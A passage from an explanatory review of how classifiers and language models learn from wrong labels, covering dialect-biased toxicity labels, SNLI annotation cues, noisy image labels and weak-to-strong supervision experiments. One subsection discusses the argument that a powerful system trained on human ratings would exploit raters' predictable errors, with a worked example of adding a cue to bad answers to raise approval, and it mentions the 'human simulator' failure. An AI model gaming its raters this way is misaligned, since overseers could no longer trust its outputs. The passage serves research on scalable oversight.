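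The skew also carried over to tweets outside the training data. In a collection of 56 million tweets, the same network gave tweets in African American English an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for tweets in white-aligned English. In another collection, whose users had reported their race, the averages were 20.0% for Black users and 13.5% for white users. Nobody had labelled these tweets, so reading the difference as error assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally toxic on average. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a similar 2019 study, in which classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets all showed the same bias.

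Sap and colleagues showed that better instructions can change labels, but they didn't train a classifier on the new labels, so their experiment didn't measure how much those labels would improve a model.

### What a test set from the same annotators misses

The network trained on the smaller collection was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%) when measured against the annotators' own labels. As in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation, the test labels had the same skew as the training labels, so the higher accuracy did not show that the network handled the dialect better.

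The same kinds of workers wrote SNLI's training and test hypotheses, so the cues also work on the test set. About two-thirds of the test items are easy in Gururangan and colleagues' sense. DIIN scores 93.4% on those items and 72.7% on the rest, but its overall score of 86.5% mainly reflects the easy ones. Checking the test labels more carefully wouldn't reveal the problem either, because they are mostly right.

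Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for the training and test sets. This exposes the habits of individual annotators, as it did for OpenBookQA, but not habits that all annotators picked up from the instructions. To expose those, the test items must come from a different process, or a tester must deliberately break the link between cue and label. For toxicity, labels from people who speak the dialect would help.

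### Language models after fine-tuning

The models in these early studies learned much of the inference task from the dataset itself. Current language models can already do the task before they are fine-tuned on it, which makes them far more robust. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) compared language models fine-tuned on 10,000 SNLI items with older models trained on the full set of about 550,000. All scored between 91% and 93% on SNLI, but on a group of harder datasets the best older model averaged 48.4%, compared with 59.6% for GPT-4o-mini and 65.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

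Before fine-tuning, however, GPT-4o-mini scored 64.8% on those harder datasets and Gemini scored 76.9%. Training on SNLI raised their SNLI scores by 7 and 10 points but lowered their scores on the harder datasets by 5 and 11. Stacey and colleagues didn't trace these losses to particular cues, and unfamiliar topics or formats could explain some of them.

In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) isolated one cue, verb frequency. General verbs tend to be more common than specific ones, and a specific statement entails a more general one. For example, if someone whispers to you, they talk to you. In inference datasets, a hypothesis is therefore more likely to be entailed if its verb is more common than the premise's. They divided a test set into items where this cue points to the right answer and items where it points to the wrong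 one. They then scored four models before and after fine-tuning, using a measure that summarises performance across decision thresholds (higher is better).

| Model | Cue right: before | Cue right: after | Cue wrong: before | Cue wrong: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

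The three small models improved by 7 to 18 points where the cue was right, and stayed about the same or got slightly worse where it was wrong. On an ordinary test set, this would have looked like progress at inference. The largest model barely changed. The training set had a much stronger frequency pattern than MNLI, so ordinary data may have a smaller effect.

These models date from 2023 to early 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) provides some newer evidence. It tested models including Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on corrupted versions of MNLI and of ANLI, a later and harder inference dataset. All the models kept much more of their performance on MNLI than on ANLI. A plausible explanation is that MNLI contains cues that survive the corruption. The models might instead have memorised MNLI, but checks for memorisation didn't single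 it out, and the one training corpus open to inspection contained far more of ANLI's premises than of MNLI's.

The premise-free baseline is harder to interpret for models that reason before they answer. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave such models the answer options without the question. The models often chose correctly, sometimes by working out what the question must have been. Inferring the question takes some skill, so a high score on partial input no longer implies that the model used a shallow shortcut.

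The dialect skew persists in newer evaluators. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a widely used toxicity model rated African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on African American English texts and frequently scored them below equivalent texts in mainstream English.

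Replacing the workers with language models doesn't remove the habits. Proebsting and Poliak gave three models the original SNLI instructions and had them write new hypotheses. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses, without the premises, scored between 86% and 96% on the new hypotheses, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4's labels were slightly more accurate than the workers', but the phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared more than 10,000 times in its 133,629 training pairs, mostly as a contradiction. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the workers' sentences scored higher on GPT-4's sentences (88%) than on the workers' own, so GPT-4 had many of the same habits in a stronger form.

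Some repairs work during or after fine-tuning. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) split the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights into components and discarded the weakest ones. On a dataset of toxic comments, this narrowed the gap caused by shortcuts by up to a factor of five while lowering accuracy by less than two points. They describe the evidence as preliminary.

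Stacey and colleagues instead replaced up to 15% of the training items (5% for each of the three labels) with ones the model was unsure about. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the harder datasets by about 1.5 points. But when one of the researchers checked 50 of the added items, 24% seemed to have wrong labels, compared with 4% in ordinary SNLI data. Among items the model had got wrong, 54% seemed to be mislabeled, and adding those didn't help.

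## Image classifiers trained on wrong labels

In most of the text datasets above, the labels were correct, but the wording reflected the annotators' habits. Researchers often use images to study wrong labels directly, because they can start with correctly labeled pictures and replace as many labels as they like. The best-known experiment of this kind seems to show that wrong labels hardly matter.

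### A hundred random labels for each correct one

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added up to 100 randomly labelled examples for each one. Some of these random labels were correct by chance. They used MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as frog and truck) and tested the networks on correctly labelled images. The two middle columns of the table follow from the amount of noise they added.

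| Dataset | Random labels per correct one | Chance of the correct label | Chance of each wrong label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | over 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 70% (in top five guesses) |

On MNIST, the network still learned to predict the correct label when it was only one percentage point more common than any other. Rolnick and colleagues attribute this to each training update being averaged over a batch of examples. Random labels push the parameters in different directions and roughly cancel out, while correct labels push them in the same direction. Larger batches made the networks more robust, as this explanation predicts. When the researchers simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy didn't fall as they added label noise.

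A network needs more correctly labeled data as the proportion of wrong labels rises. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty. Rolnick and colleagues added the random labels without reducing the number of correct ones, whereas an annotator's mistake normally takes the place of a correct label.

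Real labelling errors are rarely spread evenly, so a second test on MNIST, again with 20 noisy labels per correct one, made some wrong digits more common than others. These were the digits the network most often confused with the right one, those it least often confused with it, or digits chosen at random. The bias increased in steps until the most common wrong digit appeared as often as the correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under even noise for most of that range and dropped sharply only when the two were almost equally common. Bias towards confusable digits reduced accuracy slightly less than bias towards random ones.

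People cite this second test as evidence that systematic errors are harmless, but it had two restrictions. No wrong label was more common than the correct one, and the noise depended only on the digit's class, so a scrawled 7 was no more likely to be mislabeled than a neat one.

### When the most common label is wrong

With two possible labels, a flexible student goes wrong where the error rate e(x) exceeds one half. With more classes, the errors can be split among several wrong labels, so the correct label can be the most common with a much smaller share. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that if errors are spread evenly over K classes, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy with enough data as long as less than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong. For ten classes the limit is 90%, just above the 89.1% of labels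 that were wrong in the noisiest MNIST run of Rolnick and colleagues. If annotators all make the same mistake, the limit falls to one half.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, extended the analysis to errors that depend on the individual image. Write η_j(x) for the probability that image x truly belongs to class j, and η̃_j(x) for the probability that its label is j. They define the *relative signal strength* at x as

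M(x) = min over j of [max_i η̃_i(x) − η̃_j(x)] / [max_i η_i(x) − η_j(x)]

When the true class is certain, the strength is the probability that annotators choose the correct class minus the probability that they choose the most common wrong one, or zero if that difference is negative. If those probabilities are 60% and 30%, the strength is 0.3.

Suppose a share ε of images may have a strength no higher than some positive level κ. Zhu and colleagues prove that any method trained only on the noisy labels can then incur, in the worst case, an extra error of at least

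(K − 1)/K × ε + a term proportional to 1/(κ√n)

where n is the number of training examples. More data shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. They also prove that ordinary training, which ignores the noise, comes close to this limit. A method can only do much better if it has some other information, such as a good reason to think that two images belong to the same class. For similar reasons, the theory in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* requires labels to be informative at every input, and not merely on average.

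An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to what a classifier will learn. Suppose there are two possible labels, and 20% of easy items carry a cue that misleads annotators. Annotators mislabel 60% of the items with the cue and 5% of the rest. Suppose also that the classifier can detect the cue, has plenty of data and outputs the most likely label. The last row assumes that 70% of harder items carry the cue and that annotators would make errors at the same rates as before, both with and without it.

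| Items | Labels wrong | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, with the cue | 60% | 100% |
| Easy, without the cue | 5% | 0% |
| All easy items | 16% | 20% |
| Harder items | 43.5% | 70% |

A classifier that chooses the most likely label removes errors that are in the minority among similar items, but repeats majority errors on all of them. Here the classifier amplifies the annotators' errors on easy items and carries them over to harder ones, where it does far worse than the annotators would have done. If the same 16% error rate had been spread evenly, the classifier would have made no errors on either set.

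Near the threshold, a small change in the overall label error rate can also greatly change the classifier's error rate. If annotators mislabelled 40% rather than 60% of the items with the cue, the overall label error rate would fall only from 16% to 12%, but the classifier's error rate on harder items would fall from 70% to zero. The error rates of real networks should change less abruptly, because their data are limited and they may detect a cue only some of the time.

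### Human errors and synthetic errors

Human errors do pass the threshold for some classes, such as the streetcars mentioned earlier. To compare human errors with synthetic ones more broadly, Wei and colleagues had three online workers label each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Individual workers were wrong about 18% of the time and the majority vote 9% of the time. The researchers also built a deliberately bad set by using a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one, which mislabelled 40% of the images. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they collected one label per image, and 40% of those labels were wrong.

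The researchers divided the pictures in each CIFAR-10 class into five groups of similar appearance to check whether the labeling errors depended on the image. The patterns of error differed clearly between groups. For example, deer in one group received different wrong labels from deer in another.

They then made a synthetic version of each set of labels that kept the rate at which workers mistook each class for each of the others, but placed the errors on random images within the class. The table shows the accuracy of the same kind of network after standard training on each version.

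| Training labels | Labels wrong (%) | Accuracy, human errors (%) | Accuracy, synthetic errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, correct | 0 | 92.9 | – |
| CIFAR-10, majority of three | 9.0 | 87.8 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10, one worker | 17.2 | 85.0 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of three | 40.2 | 77.7 | 86.7 |
| CIFAR-100, one worker | 40.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |

On CIFAR-10, human errors lowered the network's accuracy more than synthetic errors did at every error rate. One worker's labels, 17.2% of which were wrong, lowered it by 7.9 points, compared with 1.9 points for the synthetic version. The network was still more accurate than the worker's labels, since the 7.9-point drop was less than half their error rate.

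Majority voting halved the label error rate but raised accuracy by only 2.8 points. A plausible reason is that voting mostly removed isolated mistakes, which had little effect on the network's accuracy anyway.

The gap is widest for the worst-of-three labels, probably in part because of how Wei and colleagues built that set. They used a wrong label whenever at least one of three workers gave one, which nobody would do in practice. If 30% of workers would misread an image, and they err independently, the chance that at least one of three does so is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. Many errors that only a minority of workers would make are therefore more likely than not to end up in the labels.

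On CIFAR-100, human and synthetic label errors did almost equal damage. The streetcars come from this dataset, and their majority label is still wrong in the synthetic version. Some of the errors are also debatable. For example, workers often labelled a picture of a man holding a flatfish "man", while the official label was "flatfish".

Training methods can undo some of the damage from human errors. DivideMix, a method that treats suspicious labels as missing and lets the networks fill them in, reached 92.6% accuracy on the worst-of-three labels, compared with 95.4% on correct ones. Zhu and colleagues got the best results of the time on these datasets by more or less ignoring the noise and training a simple linear classifier on features that another network had learned without labels. So for everyday photographs, a student seems able to correct most human errors if its features capture well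 which images are alike.

### Early learning and memorisation

DivideMix identifies suspicious labels by relying on networks' tendency to fit correct labels before wrong ones. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves this tendency for a small network and artificial images. Each image combines a signal shared by its whole class with a patch of noise unique to that image. Labels flip at random with a probability below one half.

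1. Early in training, the correctly labelled images all push the network towards the shared signal. The network fits them and also assigns the mislabelled images to their true classes, against their labels.
2. Once it fits the correctly labelled images well, they contribute little to the loss. Most of what remains comes from the mislabelled images, and the network reduces it by memorising their unique patches.

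In the second stage, the network gets worse at classifying new images that contain patches resembling those it memorised. Developers can avoid some of this damage by stopping training early. They can also keep only the examples with a small loss, since these are more likely to have correct labels.

Both remedies assume that wrong labels have nothing in common. If thousands of mislabelled images share a cue, a network could learn that cue in the first stage, much as it learns the shared signal. The proof doesn't cover this case, but Wei and colleagues' measurements are consistent with it. They counted the training images that a network got wrong with more than 95% confidence, and found more after training on human labels than on the synthetic versions. They attribute this to people making their mistakes on misleading images.

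When a classifier memorises a wrong label, the error mostly affects that image and close copies of it. If the classifier instead learns a mistaken rule, the error affects every new image that has the cue the rule relies on.

### Wrong labels that resemble correct ones

Researchers need realistic label errors to test remedies, but the usual methods of generating errors may not produce them. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) points out that a common method generates image-dependent errors using randomly chosen directions in the data, and these errors may look nothing like the mistakes medical experts make.

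In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) degraded CIFAR-10 images with blur, grain, low contrast and similar effects, ran four image classifiers on them, and used the answer of one, picked at random, as the label. They compared the results with an existing benchmark, in which imperfect classifiers label undamaged images. Both groups of students in the table trained on undamaged images, so only the labels differed. In Co-Teaching, two networks pass each other the examples with the smallest loss.

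| Source of the errors | Labels wrong (%) | Standard training (%) | Co-Teaching (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect classifiers | 47.8 | 63.3 | 65.8 |
| Low contrast | 47.3 | 59.1 | 42.8 |
| Grain | 49.2 | 60.6 | 44.9 |
| Pixelation | 58.2 | 46.5 | 27.1 |

Co-Teaching helped slightly with one source of errors but lost about 16 points with two others, although just under half the labels were wrong in each case. Islam and colleagues attribute the failure to classes whose labels are wrongly given to images from many other classes. Grain made the classifiers label so many other things "frog" that only 24% of the images with that label showed one. In such cases, an example's loss is a poor guide to whether its label is right, and selecting by loss can discard the correct labels.

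They also suggest that the wrong labels were easy to learn because they matched the damaged images. That can't be the full explanation, because Co-Teaching failed even when the student saw only undamaged images. DivideMix also did badly, but its failure is weaker evidence because it reached only about 70% in these experiments when a tenth of the labels were wrong, far below its results in Wei and colleagues' study. At error rates of about 10% and 20%, the two sources of errors led to similar accuracy. All the labels came from other image classifiers, and people might choose different wrong classes.

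### The dispute over raters' errors

These experiments became part of an argument about whether people can safely train advanced AI on human ratings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the pessimistic case in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wrote that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a model that learns their ratings perfectly also learns the errors. If a powerful system then maximises the ratings it expects, he argued, that will lead it to the cases that raters get wrong, with fatal results.

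Critics replied that networks generalise well from very noisy labels, and cited Rolnick and colleagues, including their test with biased errors. Defenders of Yudkowsky answered that the correct label in that test was always at least as common as any other, and that accuracy collapsed when a wrong label became equally common. They took this to confirm that a network learns whatever label people give most often. The critics objected that mislabelling a digit 40% of the time is also a regular, easily described error, yet errors below the point of the tie had done little harm.

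The defenders are right that the experiment never included a case in which the most common label was wrong, so it can't show that networks correct such errors. But the critics are also right that regularity alone isn't enough for an error to mislead a classifier. The wrong label also has to be the most common one among items that the classifier can tell apart from the rest, and most human errors on CIFAR-10 don't seem to meet this condition.

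The best predictor of the ratings does include the errors, and Rolnick and colleagues' results are compatible with this. In their biased test, a perfect predictor of the labels would have given the correct digit a probability of only about 14%. The network scored well because the test counted only its top answer. Much of the disagreement arises because one side was talking about the probabilities a model learns and the other about its top answer.

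It is less clear whether a real network learns the errors as fully as a perfect predictor would. If stronger models fit human errors more closely, Yudkowsky's concern would be more serious for more capable models. Northcutt and colleagues found some evidence on ImageNet that stronger models do fit them more closely. They ranked 34 models on the test images whose labels reviewers had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first against the original wrong labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, ranked last against the original labels and first against the corrected ones. The models hadn't trained on these images, so they couldn't have memorised the labels.

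Another possible explanation, which Northcutt and colleagues note, is that developers may have tuned the larger models to score well on the flawed test set. The choice of images may also matter, because the corrected labels began as guesses by ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18. On the full test set, correcting the labels left the ranking of the models largely unchanged.

None of these experiments tests the last step, in which a system searches for whatever scores highest. They all used ordinary test images, not images selected to fool the classifier. Rolnick and colleagues state that their findings concern errors that were not introduced by an adversary.

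The majority threshold also gives less protection when a model's probability is used as a score. Suppose raters approve 5% of ordinary bad answers, 40% of bad answers that contain a cue and 95% of good answers. A classifier that picks the more likely verdict classifies all three kinds of answer correctly. But a system trained to raise the predicted approval rate still gains 35 percentage points by adding the cue to a bad answer. A good answer would score higher, but the system may not be able to produce one on hard tasks.

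## Language models trained on six kinds of wrong label

The image experiments left open whether a more capable student copies more or fewer of its supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, tested this with language models of very different sizes. They used a small model in place of a fallible person and trained larger models on its labels. Every task also had correct labels, so the researchers could see which errors the larger models had picked up. They also replaced the small model's errors with artificial ones at the same rate, to see how much the kind of error matters.

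### Weak-to-strong training

The basic experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels for half of a dataset. This model is the supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label the other half, and train a larger model (the student) on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

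The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, compares the three accuracies:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

One of their smaller experiments used photographs. The supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right on 56.6% of the test images. The student was a simple classifier built on the features of a newer vision model. It reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels, so it recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of about 42%. A PGR of 0% means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 100% means it does as well as it would with correct labels.

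The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language datasets converted to yes-or-no questions, PGR was above 20% even across the widest gaps in size and often above 50% for the largest students. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, where the task is to predict which reply people preferred, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

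### How much the students copied

A student can be more accurate than its supervisor and still repeat most of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues measured copying by how often the student and the supervisor gave the same answer to test questions. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, its student is right on 75%, and they agree on 85%. For the student to be 5 points more accurate while disagreeing on 15% of the questions, it must correct the supervisor on 10% and make new mistakes on 5%. The supervisor is wrong on 30%, so the student repeats two-thirds of its errors. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on only 60% of the questions.

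A student that always answered correctly would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. In the experiments, students often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more than that, on all three kinds of task and at every model size, so they had copied some of the errors.

The way accuracy changed during training suggests that the students had learned patterns in the errors. On the reward-model data, students much larger than their supervisors improved at first and then got worse, well before they had seen the whole dataset once. Image networks get worse late in training because they memorise individual wrong labels, but these students had not yet seen any example twice, and memorising them would not explain why the students' answers to new questions became less accurate.

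To estimate how much PGR was lost by training to the end, the researchers used the correct test labels to stop each run at its best point, which nobody could do in practice. This raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the reward-model data and by 15 on the language datasets. Stopping when agreement with the supervisor's labels was highest, which requires no correct labels, achieved only about a third of the gain on the language datasets.

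### Errors a student can reproduce exactly

In these experiments the supervisor's errors were whatever a small language model got wrong, and nobody knew how easily a student could learn them. Burns and colleagues therefore built a simpler test in which they controlled how easy the errors were to learn. They recorded a mid-sized model's internal activations on each question in SciQ, a science question set. They then trained only *linear probes*, which predict an answer from a weighted sum of those activations, without changing the model itself.

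The supervisor was a probe that could use only the first k activations, while the student could use all of them. The student could thus reproduce the supervisor perfectly by giving zero weight to the rest. The supervisor trained on 10,000 questions with correct labels and then labelled another 13,000 for the student. Three versions of the experiment differed only in the errors:

| Errors in the labels | Result |
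|---|---|
| Those of the limited probe | Student barely better than the supervisor |
| Random flips, at the same accuracy | Student much more accurate than its labels |
| Those of a probe with 300 activations, plus random flips | Student about as accurate as the 300-activation probe without the flips |

In the mixed version, which had both kinds of error, the student removed the random flips and kept the systematic errors, as the arithmetic of expected disagreement predicts. In the first version, the student didn't match its supervisor exactly, probably because limited data and a mild penalty on large weights made a perfect copy harder to learn.

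A linear probe can't change the model's representations, whereas full fine-tuning can. The probe's supervisor also gave answers that were designed to be easy to reproduce, while the errors in a fine-tuned student's training labels may be harder to express using the features it already has.

### Six sets of labels with the same error rate

For the test with full fine-tuning, the researchers made six sets of labels for each of several language datasets. One set contained the weak model's labels. They made each of the other five by flipping as many correct labels as the weak model had got wrong. The right-hand column of the table gives the rule a student would have to learn to reproduce each set perfectly, based on how the researchers made the set.

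| Labels that are wrong | Rule that reproduces the labels |
|---|---|
| Those the weak model got wrong | Answer as the weak model would |
| A random selection | None |
| Those of the longest prompts | Answer correctly, but reverse the answer if the prompt is long |
| Those of the shortest prompts | Answer correctly, but reverse the answer if the prompt is short |
| Those on which the ceiling model is least sure | Reverse the answer on doubtful items |
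| Those on which the ceiling model is most confidently right | Reverse the answer on the clearest items |

Burns and colleagues plotted PGR separately for each dataset and reported that it varied wildly with the kind of error. They named random flips as one kind that students generalise well from.

They also tracked how often the student agreed with the labels as training went on:

- With the weak model's own labels, there was often an early period in which the student generalised well, followed by one in which it learned the supervisor's errors.
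- With errors on the longest prompts, the student began to fit the errors much sooner.
- With random flips, the student often kept improving throughout, because it learned the task from the correct labels without learning to predict the wrong ones.

Mislabeling only the longest prompts is an extreme case of systematic error. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the error rate e(x) is 1 for the longest quarter of the prompts and 0 for the rest. A student that learned both the task and the length rule would be right on 75% of similar items, the same as its labels, so its PGR would be zero. If 60% of the prompts on a harder test were above the length at which the labels reverse, the student would be right on only 40% of the test, which is worse than guessing. The researchers tested only on items like those in the training set, so they didn't measure this.

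The two sets based on the ceiling model's confidence are harder to reason about. On doubtful items, the student has little prior knowledge that would contradict a wrong label, but it would also have made many mistakes there with correct labels, so the wrong labels have less accuracy to remove. On the clearest items, every wrong label contradicts an answer the student can easily work out. The student may not learn these labels at first, but its own confidence also reliably indicates where the labels are wrong, and with enough training it could learn to use that. People rarely mislabel the clearest items by accident, although a saboteur might do so deliberately.

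### Writing the label into the prompt

In a final test, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's labels as easy to copy as they could. They added a sentence to every question stating the supervisor's verdict, such as "I think this is correct", and then asked for the student's own verdict. The student could match its training labels perfectly by repeating the supervisor's verdict.

Average PGR fell from about 20% on the original questions to 0.2% (±0.3 percentage points). The students had the same knowledge and labels as before, but they could now predict the labels much more easily than by answering the questions. This result is the strongest evidence in the paper that students copy systematic errors when copying is easy. The case is artificial, because real annotators don't write their verdicts into the questions. The nearest natural equivalent is probably a model that can work out from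 a question what most people would answer.

### Why larger students copied fewer errors

Burns and colleagues found that when the supervisor was wrong, larger students' answers matched its answers less often than smaller students' did, even though all the students had trained on the same labels without early stopping. One would expect larger students to copy more, since they can fit more complicated patterns.

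Their explanation is that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when data is limited. Earlier research had found that models struggle to reproduce another model's outputs even when they are large enough to do so. A small model's mistakes depend on what it failed to learn, and a larger model already has a representation of the task but not of those gaps. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives a mathematical version of this idea for tasks with numerical answers, where the student's gain over its supervisor is at least as large as its misfit to the supervisor's labels.

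Part of the trend would have appeared even if larger students were just as likely to copy errors. A larger model can correctly answer more of the questions that the supervisor gets wrong, so it will share fewer of the supervisor's errors whatever labels it trains on. Isolating copying would require measuring how often the ceiling model makes the same errors after training on correct labels. Goel and colleagues accounted for this by counting only the items that a ceiling model got right.

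Burns and colleagues warn that human supervision may work less well than their results suggest. Language models learn from so much human writing that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, including their mistakes. The students in these experiments had no comparable training in predicting the output of small language models. A student trained on human labels might therefore learn to report what a person would say, a failure that researchers call the *human simulator*. If so, larger models would copy human errors more than smaller ones do, reversing the trend in the experiments.

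The warning is a prediction that the experiments don't test directly. It is consistent with the label-in-the-prompt result and with the ImageNet ranking, in which a large network matched people's wrong labels better than a small one did, though the ranking has other possible explanations. Whether the prediction holds may depend largely on the type of error. Human misconceptions are common in pretraining text, but so are corrections of them, and a model trained on both can represent the truth as well as the mistake.

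A student that gives wrong answers may still represent the right ones. The researchers fine-tuned students on a supervisor's labels, then trained a linear probe on the students' activations using correct labels. Across several datasets, the probe was right on 78% of items, compared with 72% for a probe on the model before fine-tuning and 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to recover from the model's activations, even though the model's own answers were less accurate than the probe's.

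### The confidence loss

If students know more than their answers reveal, then letting them overrule their supervisors should help. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for standing by its own opinion:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, supervisor's label) + α × CE(student, student's own verdict)

CE is the cross-entropy, a standard loss. The student's own verdict is its current probability rounded to 0 or 1. The cut-off for rounding splits each batch of examples in half, which assumes that the two answers are equally common. The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

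The formula amounts to training the student on a weighted average of the supervisor's prediction and its own. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement an 80% chance of being true and the student predicts that it is false, which counts as 0. The target is 0.80 when α is zero. When α reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0, or 0.20, which is closer to the student's prediction than to the supervisor's. Raising α gradually matters because the student first has to learn from the supervisor what the task is.

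On the language datasets, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It worked mainly by making the student agree less with the supervisor on items the supervisor got wrong. In a few cases the student agreed with the truth more often than with the labels it had trained on. The loss did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, and it helped little when student and supervisor were close in size. When the prompt included the supervisor's label, average PGR with the loss was only about 5%, plus or minus 11 points, though a few tasks showed clear gains.

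The other tasks needed different methods. For chess puzzles, the researchers trained a series of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before. For the reward-model data, they first trained the student to generate the replies in the dataset, ignoring which ones people had preferred, and this raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. In *weak to strong*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI replicated the study with the open models Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B, and found that students consistently beat supervisors on 21 language datasets. The group tried many modifications, but only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

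The confidence loss strengthens a student's prediction whether or not it is right. If the student and supervisor give the same wrong answer, both parts of the target favor it, and the loss makes the student more confident in it. Canavan and colleagues note that such losses resemble the unsupervised techniques they tested. When they asked for the factual accuracy of political statements, nearly all of those techniques produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. A confidence loss may similarly strengthen a prediction about something other than the question asked.

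### Deciding which labels to trust

Later work has tried to identify wrong labels before the student learns from them. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) found that some of a weak supervisor's labels harm the student. They trained a classifier to recognise questions the student can already answer, and used the student's own answers as labels for those questions. For the rest, they used smoothed versions of the supervisor's labels. This approach beat competing methods on three benchmarks.

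In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small neural network, called a *trust function*, to estimate the probability that a supervisor's answer is correct from the supervisor's internal activations at the end of the answer. They trained it on a dataset with correct labels, such as general-knowledge questions, and applied it to other datasets of the same format without correct labels. The student then trained only on the answers that the trust function rated most likely to be correct. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions for two of their eight students.

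| Accuracy (%) | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| Student before training | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| Trained on a random selection of the supervisor's labels | 74.7 | 86.0 |
| Trained where two weak supervisors agreed | 76.7 | 85.1 |
| Trained on the most trusted labels | 80.9 | 87.1 |
| Trained on correct labels | 81.2 | 87.0 |

The trusted labels worked almost as well as correct ones. For five of the eight students, the difference was not statistically significant. Of the other three, one did better with the trusted labels and two did better with correct labels. Agreement between two supervisors was a less reliable filter, as one would expect if weak models share errors.

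These figures also expose a weakness of PGR. The OLMo student was right on 73.8% of the questions before it had seen a single label, which already amounts to a PGR of 81%. Training on random labels from the supervisor raised this to 83%, which looks impressive but is a gain of less than one point in accuracy. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure from the untrained student instead of the supervisor:

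recovery = (student − untrained student) / (ceiling − untrained student)

By this measure, the random selection recovered 12% of the possible gain and the trusted labels recovered 96%. When students already know much of the task, as current models usually do, a high PGR may show little about what they learned from the labels.

The filter changes both which items the student sees and how many of their labels are wrong. On the multiple-choice questions, 98% of the trusted labels were correct, and they tended to be for the easier items. In effect, the trust function selects an easy training set with clean labels, and the student has to generalise from it. On a set of competition maths problems, only 69% of the trusted labels were correct, but the results were still good. With a supervisor that solved 4.3% of the test problems, an 8-billion-parameter student's accuracy rose from 18.9% to 26.6%,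 compared with 27.4% after training on correct labels. Training on a random selection of the supervisor's labels raised it to 26.0%, so the filter added little there.

Trust functions transferred poorly when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. They also depend on correct labels for the original dataset. If the people who supplied those labels shared a misconception, the trust function would learn to rate answers that repeat it as trustworthy. So far, the method has been tested only on detecting a small model's errors, measured against reliable answers.

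### Modelling the supervisor's errors

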